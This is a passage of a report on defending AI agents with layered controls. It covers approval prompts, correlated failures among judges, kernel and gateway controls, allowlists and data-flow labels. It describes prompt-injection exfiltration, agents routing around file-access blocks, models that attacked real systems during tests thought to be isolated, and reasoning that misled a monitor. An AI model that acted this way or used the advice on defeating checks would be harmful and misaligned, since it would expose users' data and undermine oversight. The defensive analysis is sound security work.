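The information in an approval prompt also affects how many unsafe requests people approve. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice records into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can't see the problem from the request. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of each action, 43% when it gave the exact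 details of the call, and 33% when it added the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. Approval fell to 24% when the prompt presented the same facts as a statement of the action's consequence, although this last improvement could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds, against 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

A reviewer with the agent's history can catch problems that a check on the pending call would miss, but it depends on the software that compiled that history. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. If the monitor misses a violation, the problem isn't stated in the reviewer's prompt, so the reviewer will probably miss it too.

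Approval prompts also fail outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

Yan's study shows that people may approve an excessive action even after a model has correctly referred it to them. In one group, a model reviewed all 18 actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never delete anything", but chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules. They later approved 67% of the excessive actions referred to them. They answered about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for participants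 who were asked about every action, so the number of prompts alone does not explain why they approved so many. Most of the excessive actions were mild, and some participants may have wanted the travel insurance, but Yan counted any action the task did not call for as excessive, whatever the participant preferred.

If reviewers tire, a check that refers more actions to them can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gradually becomes less so. When the check referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired when they arrived. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many harmless requests before the dangerous one. Turan assumed the shape of the decline, so the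 simulation shows how too many referrals could do harm but does not measure how quickly real people tire.

### Why checks fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between automatic checks on agents' actions. Yang ran a set of 174 text-pattern rules and several model judges on the same 560 dangerous actions:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
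|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models as judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were less accurate than the second judge but added far more protection, because they failed on different actions.

Yang converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers, *n*:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

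Here *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, *n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. Pairing the rules with a judge gave between 1.8 and 2.1 layers, depending on the judge.

Pairing models from different companies helped only slightly more than pairing models from the same company. Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of four judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, and these pairs were worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs of Claude models. Yang also cites earlier studies which found that models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer, and that models with more errors in common were worse at overseeing one another.

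Some of this overlap arises because certain cases are hard for every judge. As Yang recounts, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that programs written by separate teams will fail together if some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams never communicate. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on the method, and concludes that the true share can't be determined from the data.

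Checks that read the same input can also all miss the same information. For example, a command may look harmless but run a script whose contents are not in that input. People can overlook a script's contents even when they are available. In scalex.dev's game, a log above the prompt contained the script's contents, but players still missed 53% of the attacks hidden behind a familiar script name, compared with 28% of other attacks of the same general kind.

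Two layers should be less likely to make the same errors if they have different inputs. Anthropic makes this argument about auto mode, where the action classifier never reads the text that the probe scans. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic does not report how often both miss the same attack.

Shared training data may also cause layers to fail together, since two classifiers trained on the same collection of attacks may both miss an attack unlike anything in it. There is little direct evidence for this. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for chat models, including two detectors trained on the same examples. Of all 21 pairs, those two detectors had the most strongly correlated failures, at 0.65. However, two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, so the difference could easily be noise.

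An attacker also gains an advantage from knowing which layer refused a request. Suppose two independent checks each miss 1% of attempts. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. One who knows which check blocked the attempt may be able to work on each separately, in about 100 attempts each, as long as a change that gets past one check does not trigger the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite 2026 work by McKenzie and colleagues, who broke through a series of safeguards one stage at a time. A developer can make this harder by returning the same plain refusal whichever layer blocked the request, although the agent then has less information for correcting an honest mistake.

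Yang's results, including the formal tests, do not establish that rules and judges are independent. The rules had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because their author had used those collections to tune or patch them. On 558 risky shell commands from another research team, every check missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests.

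### Testing the whole stack

Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But three judges together had already caught all the additional actions these rules caught, so the stack's miss rate did not change.

An extra check also adds less when the original check is strong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict whether a guardrail's verdict is right. Those given examples in their prompts improved accuracy by 25.8 percentage points over trusting Granite Guardian, a fairly weak guardrail, but by only 13.6 points over trusting a stronger one based on GPT-OSS.

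A measured miss rate can depend on whether referrals to a human count as catches. One of Yang's judges, GPT-5.5, often referred actions to a human instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if every referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if none does. The true figure depends on what the human reviewer decides, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the excessive actions that a model had referred to them.

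Layers can also interfere with one another, which can't be predicted from testing each one separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed their seven safeguards around two older open models and attacked the full stack with requests for harmful content. On the model they studied most closely, the best safeguard alone let through 3% of attacks and the full stack let through 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They then removed that safeguard and tested the other six together. The best of the six let through 65% alone, and their separate results suggested that the six together would let through 47%. Together they let through 57%, so more than half of the expected gain disappeared.

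The seven-layer stack also refused more harmless requests than the separate results suggested, 83% rather than 60%. Of 100 harmless requests, it refused 23 that no safeguard refused alone. Some layers rewrote the prompt or changed how the model answered, so the others received different material than in their own tests. The study concerns chat models from 2023, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but an agent's layers can affect one another in the same way. Willison (2026) describes runs of Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code in which the agent noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode refused the command.

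### Redundancy in bridges and in security

The Economist complained that AI engineers treat each vulnerability as an error that more training data and better prompts will fix, and argued that they should learn from Victorian builders, who worked with unreliable iron. Willison mostly agreed that people who build on language models should think about tolerances and redundancy, and objected only to relying on such measures for security.

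Redundancy works well against accidents. Suppose an agent mistakenly attempts ten destructive actions a year and its only check misses 10% of them, so about one a year does damage. A second, independent check with the same miss rate would reduce this to about one every ten years. If the second check instead missed half of what the first missed, the agent would still do damage only about once every two years. Victorian builders faced a similar problem with overlap, because two beams from the same bad foundry might both crack. But nobody was looking for the weakest part of the bridge to attack. The Economist mentions dishonest suppliers as well as incompetent ones, but a supplier who sold poor iron did not choose which beam would fail.

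An attacker can choose what to send, and needs to find only one message that every layer misses. Even so, in *Gandalf the Red* (2025), each of three defences for language models caught some attacks that the other two missed, so the combination stopped more than any one of them. Extra layers, like a lower miss rate on a single check, raise the number of attempts an attacker needs, but this gives little protection when attempts are easy to make. A layer's strength also varies with the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed's best safeguard let through 3% of one type of attack and 19% of another, although the second type used only a thirtieth as much computation in its search.

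The Economist's advice therefore suits accidents and attackers who can make only a few attempts, while Willison's suits attackers who can easily keep trying. The email assistant faces both. A second model that reviews outgoing replies is worth adding to catch an accidental disclosure such as the hospital appointment, particularly if it has different information from the first. A rule on recipients is better than a third or fourth reviewing model for keeping password-reset emails from a stranger who can write as often as they like.

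## How do structural controls fail?

A formal guardrail usually keeps running after one of its assumptions has failed. For example, the email assistant's recipient check would still approve messages to an attacker whom an injected instruction had added to the address book. Structural controls for agents depend on at least five assumptions: every action passes through the control, the allowed destinations are safe, the environment matches its specification, the labels and rules are correct, and permitted answers reveal no other information.

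### Actions that bypass the control

Complete mediation is hard to achieve because tool calls are only one of the ways an agent can affect the world. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 of these ways and compare them with eight placements for a control. The placements range from no control at all, through gateways that inspect traffic between the harness and its tools, to the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every program's access to files and networks.

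Five paths escape every placement below the kernel:

- The harness's own code reads or writes a file, or opens a connection, directly.
- The agent's code contacts another program on the same computer, which acts for it or passes data on.
- The harness hands a task to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A program that the agent started keeps running after the tool call has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back into the harness.

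Combining several controls below the kernel doesn't help with these five, because none of those controls covers any of them. A developer who moves the control to the kernel gains coverage but loses most of the meaning:

| Placement | Paths it always checks | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 of 15 | The full text of each request |
| Gateway in front of all tool servers | 3 of 15 | The full text of each request |
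| The harness's own permission system | 5 of 15 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| Kernel | 13 of 15 | File paths, network addresses and the history of each program |

A kernel control can record that a program opened `/data/r.txt`, but not which tool call or session led to it. It also records programs unrelated to the agent. It could not enforce the airline's rule that customers may cancel only their own tickets, because a cancellation looks like any other network traffic to the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend pairing kernel monitoring with checks in the harness. Most of the products they classified have narrower coverage, and gateways were the largest group.

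The counts in the table come from analysing the designs. The test workload covered only four of the 15 paths. It used 15 scripted actions and no language model, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. The results matched the predictions for all four paths. Only one of the five escaping paths, direct file and network operations, was tested, so the findings for the other four escaping paths come only from analysis.

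ActPlane, the one kernel control in the test, also fell well short of its theoretical coverage. It checked seven of the 15 actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because a kernel control covers only the operations its developers have connected it to. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that the system catches indirect actions that a check on tool calls can't observe, and that it adds 1.9% to 8.4% overhead. In these results, "checked" means only that an action reached a control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

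Structural controls in two real products failed because each left a gap. Willison recounts that Google's programming tool Antigravity blocked its file-reading tools from opening certain files, but the agent worked out that it could read them with a shell command. A limit in the operating system would have covered both routes. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before the user had agreed to trust the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that exploited this. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

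A monitor can find such gaps by comparing the kernel's record of effects with the control's log of decisions, as guardscope does. If an effect has no matching decision, an action has gone around the control, and a person or a model can then investigate. However, some structural controls make monitoring harder. Anthropic runs Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, inside a virtual machine, and companies found that their security software could not inspect what happened there. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

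### Allowed destinations

Claude's web-fetching tool refuses any address the model has composed itself. Until July 2026, the tool would follow links on pages it had already fetched. A hostile site can learn private details from which of its links the agent chooses, so Anthropic stopped the tool from following them (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation had already warned of a residual risk and suggested limiting the tool to known safe domains. Cowork used a list of such domains, which included Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. The control depended on traffic to this service being harmless, but an attacker could get files uploaded to their own account there. To prevent this, Anthropic now allows only requests that carry the session's own credential.

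Anthropic concludes that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter on destinations. Each entry gives the agent every function the domain offers, including ones that whoever wrote the list never considered.

Willison describes three more cases. Salesforce's agent product trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so anyone could buy it. Antigravity's default list included a public service that records incoming requests for whoever set it up. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could load images from outside addresses and carry data out that way. A developer has to ask who controls a destination now, what the service there can do, and where the data might go next. Gaps like these are consistent with OpenAI's warning that Lockdown Mode cannot guarantee against exfiltration.

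Logs are of little use after this kind of leak because, as Anthropic points out, they show only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore inspects what tools return before the model reads it, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks. A model that judges outgoing actions could also flag an upload when the request was to summarise a folder. The web-fetching leak would have been harder to detect this way, because each step looked like ordinary browsing and a monitor would have had to examine the whole series of fetches.

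### A test network that was not isolated

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this too. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the machines connected. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

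The earliest incident took place in January, but Anthropic found the first three only in late July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar breach (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either.

Anthropic had run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do. That was acceptable only because the machines were supposed to be isolated, so one wrong setting removed most of the protection. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

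The main repair is to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. A new classifier looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is open, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while the first is still a valid instruction.

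Anthropic then tested whether its existing monitors would have caught three of the incidents:

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that auto mode would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions flagged later by a monitor that read the model's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged, share not given |
| The same monitor without the reasoning | About 50% | Not given | None |

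Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. This supports auto mode's practice of withholding the agent's explanations from its classifier. But the research model's reasoning helped the monitor, because that model eventually recognised and described the harm. Without that description, the monitor found nothing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have flagged all three incidents.

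Auto mode did badly on the research model, perhaps because it is instructed to allow hacking exercises that the user intended, and this run looked like an ordinary exercise. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, but Anthropic built them afterwards with this kind of failure in mind, so their success is weaker evidence that they would catch the next unexpected failure.

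A much simpler monitor might have been enough. In a sealed test, the only outside connection should be the one to the model. An alert on any other connection would have shown that the isolation had failed before anyone had to judge whether the model's behaviour was dangerous.

### Wrong labels and missing rules

A system that relies on labels needs somebody to apply them correctly. *APPA* (2026), a design for information-flow control, limits its guarantee to the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. When a data source has no label and nothing resolves the gap, APPA fails closed. This handles missing labels but not wrong ones, such as the label on the file-reading tool in Bernstein's table.

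Labels are also hard to track through a language model. FIDES gives a model's output every label of its input, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as the only safe assumption at present. To use narrower labels, a developer has to estimate which sources influenced the output, and such estimates can be wrong. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, Cai and Wen's NeuroTaint system missed 13 flows of tainted data and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the misses involved text that a model had paraphrased several times or had saved and reloaded. In three others, hostile content had changed what the agent did but left little trace in the final tool call. A gate that relaxed its labels based on such estimates would no longer be a formal guardrail.

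Saved results can lose their labels too. When a company's agents share saved answers to database queries, a check that reads only the answer may find nothing sensitive in it, even though it came from a restricted column. In a simulation in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), departments received results of queries they had no permission to run. The paper's fix is to track which columns each result came from and check those columns before sharing the result.

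Missing rules are easier to find than a classifier's wrong labels. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS to turn written policies into checks, but 40 violations still got through on the retail tasks. Of these, 21 came from two clauses that the compiled rules left out entirely, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanges for the same item. All but one of the other 19 also came from clauses that the rules omitted or failed to apply to some tool. A reviewer can find such gaps by comparing the rules with the written policy clause by clause, but has no similar list for finding a classifier's misses.

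Sometimes a rule exists but the check lacks the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested an enforcement layer called Sentinel on this problem. In 599 runs, Sentinel raised five false alarms but missed 37 violations. In ten of those misses, it asked for clarification when it should have blocked the action. Precise rules tend to produce this pattern because they are usually right about the cases they cover but miss violations outside them.

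### Harm within the rules

An agent can also obey every rule about tools and destinations and still leak protected data. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested agents on a fixed task with a fixed destination, and in 60 of 120 sessions they copied protected details into the tool call. Those sessions exposed an average of 3.25 of the four protected fields. Every model configuration leaked at least once. The experiment is too small to rank the models, but it shows that approving a tool and its recipient does not control what the agent puts in the message.

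Availability is at risk as well as secrecy. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker can get an agent to run valid database queries that need a great deal of computation, which may slow or stop the service for everyone else without breaking any access rule.

A developer can narrow a tool so that it accepts only the fields a task needs, then use content checks on those fields. A text pattern can catch an exact copy of a protected value, and a model can look for a paraphrase. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses a model in this way to flag passages that seem to carry protected information, but the model can't authorise a release. When sources give different labels, the system keeps all of them.

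A judge that reads the full written policy could similarly look for calls that the compiled rules allow but the policy forbids. Some of its objections would be mistaken, but each correct one would identify a rule to add.

### Answers that reveal withheld data

Suppose that an office assistant may report average salaries but never an individual's. The ten people in a team earn £50,000 on average, and the nine other than Dana earn £48,000. Anyone who receives both averages can work out Dana's salary:

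10 × £50,000 − 9 × £48,000 = £68,000

Neither answer breaks the rule. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a study of assistants that query databases, calls this aggregation inference and describes the same technique with counts and sums. A minimum group size of five would not prevent it, because both groups are larger than that. The assistant could compare each question with those it has already answered, but a person could get around this by asking the second question in a new session or having a colleague ask it.

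A single answer can leak information about a withheld value if it depends on that value. *AgentCrypt* (2025) considers a user who is allowed to know Alice's salary but not Charlie's, and who asks for Alice's only if Charlie's meets some condition. The user can then infer something about Charlie's salary from whether the assistant answers. AgentCrypt prevents this by enforcing permissions when the agent retrieves data, so the agent never obtains the value it would need to test the condition. This doesn't protect Dana, because both averages were permitted.

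Refusals can also reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (2026) explains that an "access denied" reply confirms that a file exists, while a "file not found" reply suggests that it doesn't. The agent can pass on what it learned without copying any protected data, so ordinary taint labels won't flag the message. Giving the same reply in both cases closes this channel.

Even a program's behaviour can leak information. CaMeL's designers describe a leak in which an error changes a program's later actions. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's strict mode, which targets implicit flows, also handles this case. The designers also describe a leak through timing, but it needs a clock, which CaMeL's interpreter doesn't give to programs. In trials by Millstone and colleagues, the number of search results revealed part of a masked email address.

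*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the general form of the problem these cases share. A user may have permission to access each of several sources, but when an agent combines them into a new result, those permissions don't determine whether the user is allowed to have it. Agents make this harder because they often choose their sources as they go, so nobody can review the combination in advance. The paper describes the problem as unsolved in general. It cites an attack that split forbidden requests into harmless-looking parts and succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios.

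Structural controls are poor at handling a series of questions that gradually narrows down to one person. A model that reads the whole session might notice the pattern, but this heuristic defence is far from reliable. Sentinel's misses on deliberately risky cases were concentrated in two areas, one of which was leaks that built up over a session.

### Why structural controls need other layers

A broken structural control can fail more consistently than a fallible content check. A classifier with a 1% miss rate still stops 99 attempts in 100, but anyone who knows about a gap in an allowlist may be able to exploit it every time. However, the repair is more complete. After Anthropic stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages, no rewording of a hostile page could reopen that route. The damage therefore depends heavily on how soon someone finds and closes the gap.

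Fallible monitors are well suited to finding gaps because a single detection can be enough to prompt a repair. If a monitor detects only 10% of the actions that pass through a gap, and its misses are independent, the chance that it detects at least one of 30 such actions is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Repeated attempts therefore help the defender here instead of the attacker. But the monitor may miss nearly all of the actions for the same reason, as happened with Mythos 5, and a late detection cannot bring back data that has already left.

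The other layers also should not depend on the assumption that failed. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the wording of the prompt, the omission of the usual safeguards and the lack of live monitoring all made sense only if the machines were offline. Another measure that assumed isolation would have achieved little, but trying to open an outside connection before each run would have exposed the mistake.

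Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is a good reason to put structural controls first. But it still describes secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers. The people who set up the tests thought they had isolated the machines, so the case for layers applies to structural controls as well as to content checks.

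## What do structural controls cost in usefulness, and which agents can bear the cost?

A structural control takes away an ability that is often what people want from the agent. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, makes this objection in *Inside the lethal trifecta*. People want an agent to read their data, understand what is happening outside and act on it, and these are the three parts of the trifecta. McKerchar calls the danger "the architectural cost of usefulness", and says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to achieve anything.

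Structural controls can make an agent much less useful. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger has no privileges in the owner's mailbox, so an email assistant that has read a stranger's message would lose every privileged tool. The person who proposed the idea admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to the news site The Record.

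The same rule takes almost no usefulness away from an airline's service agent. A logged-in customer can already look up and cancel their own tickets, and an agent with only that customer's privileges can do both. Defenders of strict limits therefore reply that narrow agents lose little, because their jobs never required the dangerous combination. The test results described earlier fit this argument. Rule checks did not lower task completion in Hong and colleagues' airline tests. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the agent often has to act on what it reads, FIDES completed only about half as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But the argument is little help to someone who wants a broad agent.

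### How people treat friction

In Anthropic's August 2026 figures for Claude Code, users approved 97% of permission prompts, and many had arranged to be interrupted less often. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

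Many of the handwritten rules removed most of the protection. A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if these are shares of all active users, and about half did if they are shares of only the people who wrote rules.

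Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is good evidence that they read plans and don't approve them all by reflex. Plans come up less often than prompts to approve a command, and each covers a whole piece of work. But a plan is also a draft, which people reject when they would prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

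The bypass figure may include sessions run on disposable, isolated machines, where skipping the prompts is reasonable. Anthropic does not count those sessions separately.

### Does a strict control that people switch off protect less?

A weaker control that people keep on might prevent more harm than a strict one that they disable. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

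Suppose a strict control stops every dangerous action while it is on, but users switch it off in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, the control stops 75% of them. Auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's March test, so it would stop 83% if everyone kept it on. The strict control does better only if people leave it on in more than 83% of sessions. If users switch it off for their riskiest work, so that the unprotected quarter of sessions average twice as many dangerous actions per session as the rest, the strict control stops only 60%.

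The result is different for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Assume that the agent obeys every injected instruction, so that only the control stands in the way, and that each attempt has an independent 7% chance of getting past auto mode, the miss rate from Apollo's tests. The strict control leaves a quarter of sessions open however often the attacker tries:

| Attempts per session | Sessions breached with the strict control, off in 25% | Sessions breached with auto mode, always on |
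|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 25% | 52% |
| 50 | 25% | 97% |

The argument for the weaker control therefore holds for accidents and for attackers with only a few attempts, and fails against persistent ones.

It also depends on applying the 25% figure to structural controls, but the users Anthropic measured were escaping from prompts. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network connections, can block a forbidden connection without prompting anyone, so people have less reason to turn it off. But it can also make a task fail, which is another reason to turn it off. Anthropic's data cannot show which effect is larger.

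How much a control limits an agent's usefulness depends largely on who can turn it off. A user can turn off ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode for a single chat, but a company can withhold a credential from an agent whatever its employees prefer. Employees may then use AI tools that their employer has not approved, which security staff call shadow AI. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* cites IBM research from 2025 in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned shadow AI paid $670,000 more per data breach. Those organisations may have had weaker security in other ways too, so the figure does not show that strict controls cause such losses.

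A developer can use both kinds of control at once. A sandbox can run underneath auto mode, so a user who turns off the classifier would still have the sandbox.

### The upkeep of isolation

Isolation also takes continuing work from whoever runs the agent. McKerchar notes that most agent harnesses include a sandbox but leave it off by default. Once it is on, the operator has to keep a list of permitted network destinations and add each new service the agent needs. An agent that does open-ended research can't work within a short list. Blocked connections are also hard to diagnose, because they may look to the user like a broken tool.

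A sandbox can't protect a password that the agent needs for its job. McKerchar's stronger measure is a sealed tool. The agent chooses an operation such as `firewall.list_rules()` and supplies its parameters. Only a separate program holds the credential, and it makes the connection in a fixed format and returns only the result, so the agent can't redirect the connection. But the agent can use only the operations that a developer has defined in advance. McKerchar found no single project that provided the whole arrangement, and suggests that companies start with their three to five most sensitive systems.

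One way to share this work is to let the agent request more access. When it needs a new service, it drafts a tool definition and submits it as a proposed code change, which a person accepts or rejects. An injected instruction to install something then becomes a visible request that a reviewer can refuse. The review can take hours, and the agent can't use the service in the meantime.

Data-flow labels require developers to do work for every tool. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an open-source gateway that adds labels to existing tool servers. For each tool on a new server, a developer must describe the structure of its output, write a function that works out the labels of its results, and assign a policy. A company that connects ten servers with ten tools each would have to do this for a hundred tools and keep it all up to date. Microsoft also describes a shortcut that saves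 most of the work by using hints some tools already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it, but those hints must be accurate.

### Have products adopted separation designs?

McKerchar wrote in spring 2026 that no mainstream harness, such as Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent or Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. Microsoft has since released two implementations of related designs, both experimental and off by default.

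In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. When a developer turns FIDES on, it follows Willison's dual-LLM pattern by default and keeps untrusted text away from the main model. The release treats any unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label loses protection without warning. Bernstein's gate instead treats an unlisted tool as if it posed the greatest risk. Microsoft has asked developers whether a stricter default would suit them.

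Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add data-flow labels to Copilot CLI, a widely used programming agent. Users have to switch the feature on with a setting, and it covers only some of the tools on GitHub's server.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's "User Alignment Critic", a second model that can veto each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. Parker says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design, but it provides a different kind of protection. Chrome's planner reads web pages while it decides what to do, so a page can add a step to the plan, which CaMeL prevents. The critic then has to recognise that the step is wrong.

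Other parts of Chrome's design provide its structural protection. When the model composes a web address, ordinary code allows it only if it is a known public address, which makes it harder to hide private data there. Another control limits the agent to websites relevant to its task. The full design keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but the first version tracked only the second list. Models decide which sites are relevant, so this limit depends partly on heuristic judgement.

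There are also signs of smaller commercial use. Sequrity AI, for instance, documents a programming interface for a CaMeL-style agent. By mid-2026, the widely used products had gone from having no separation to offering it as an option, but none of these companies had made a full version the default.

### Three agents compared

An airline service agent, a coding agent and a personal email assistant differ greatly in how much they lose:

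| | Airline service agent | Coding agent | Personal email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to remove | Web access, free-form email, other customers' records | Production credentials, unlisted network destinations | Deleting mail, opening web addresses, sending without review |
| Rules code can enforce | Login first, ticket ownership, refund limits | No direct changes to the main branch, no public posts after reading private code and strangers' text | Known recipients only, no reply to someone who could not read its sources |
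| Left to heuristic checks | Tone, invented facts, whether the customer asked for compensation | Whether a command or a code change fits the request | Urgency, false claims, tactless disclosures |
| Needs a person | Exceptions and large refunds | Accepting the finished change, any work on live systems | Most replies that draw on private information |

The airline agent can bear strict limits most easily. Its database can return only the logged-in customer's records, so a customer who deceives the agent still can't access anyone else's booking. The customer might talk the agent into an undeserved refund, but a limit in code caps the loss. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 82% of the requirements in the airline benchmark. Most of the rest concern how the agent talks, where a mistake usually does less harm than a wrong cancellation.

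A coding agent loses more, because it needs to run commands and download other people's software. Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts public bug reports for a software project. It can read and write the project's files and post comments. An attacker files a report with a hidden instruction to read the project's password file and post its contents as a comment. The framework lets the agent read the file, marks the session as private, and then blocks the comment.

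The same example forbids the agent to write any file after reading an untrusted report. That suits an agent that only sorts reports, but an agent asked to fix the bug has to read the report and then write files. A more workable design would let it write to a separate branch and require a person to accept the result. Anthropic reports that Adobe and Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, already work in a similar way, with agents running unattended and engineers reviewing the finished code changes. The reviewer then judges a whole piece of work, as with a plan, instead of approving every command.

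Labels can also leave much coding work uninterrupted. GitHub's tool server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. A policy can then block public posts only when a session contains both kinds of content, so it doesn't block an agent that stays within one kind of repository. The "trusted" label can be wrong, however, because a private repository may contain a package or document that an outsider wrote.

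The email assistant is the hardest case. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who has also emailed Alex, is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to know them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so the system won't send a reply to Marco without approval.

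This prevents the leak, but it would also hold a reply telling Marco that Thursday suits Alex for lunch. The harness could avoid this by opening a fresh session for each email thread. A reply based only on messages Marco has already seen would tell him nothing new, so the harness could send it automatically. But the assistant then couldn't check Alex's calendar or other emails, and many urgent messages need one or the other.

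Most useful replies would therefore still need the owner's approval, perhaps dozens of times a day. McKerchar expects people to start clicking through when an agent asks 50 times a day. Having the assistant save drafts is probably the best compromise, since the owner can see and edit the actual message, which may hold attention better than a yes-or-no prompt. But the owner still has to read every draft, which uses up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

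### What security institutions advise

September 2026 guidance from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts the main control at the tool call. Help Net Security reports that the guidance recommends software refuse every call that no rule permits, and describes this as the most critical design pattern for securing agents. High-impact actions should go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high. The guidance also advises against giving any one component all three parts of the trifecta. AWS has a commercial interest because it developed Cedar, one of the two policy tools the guidance names.

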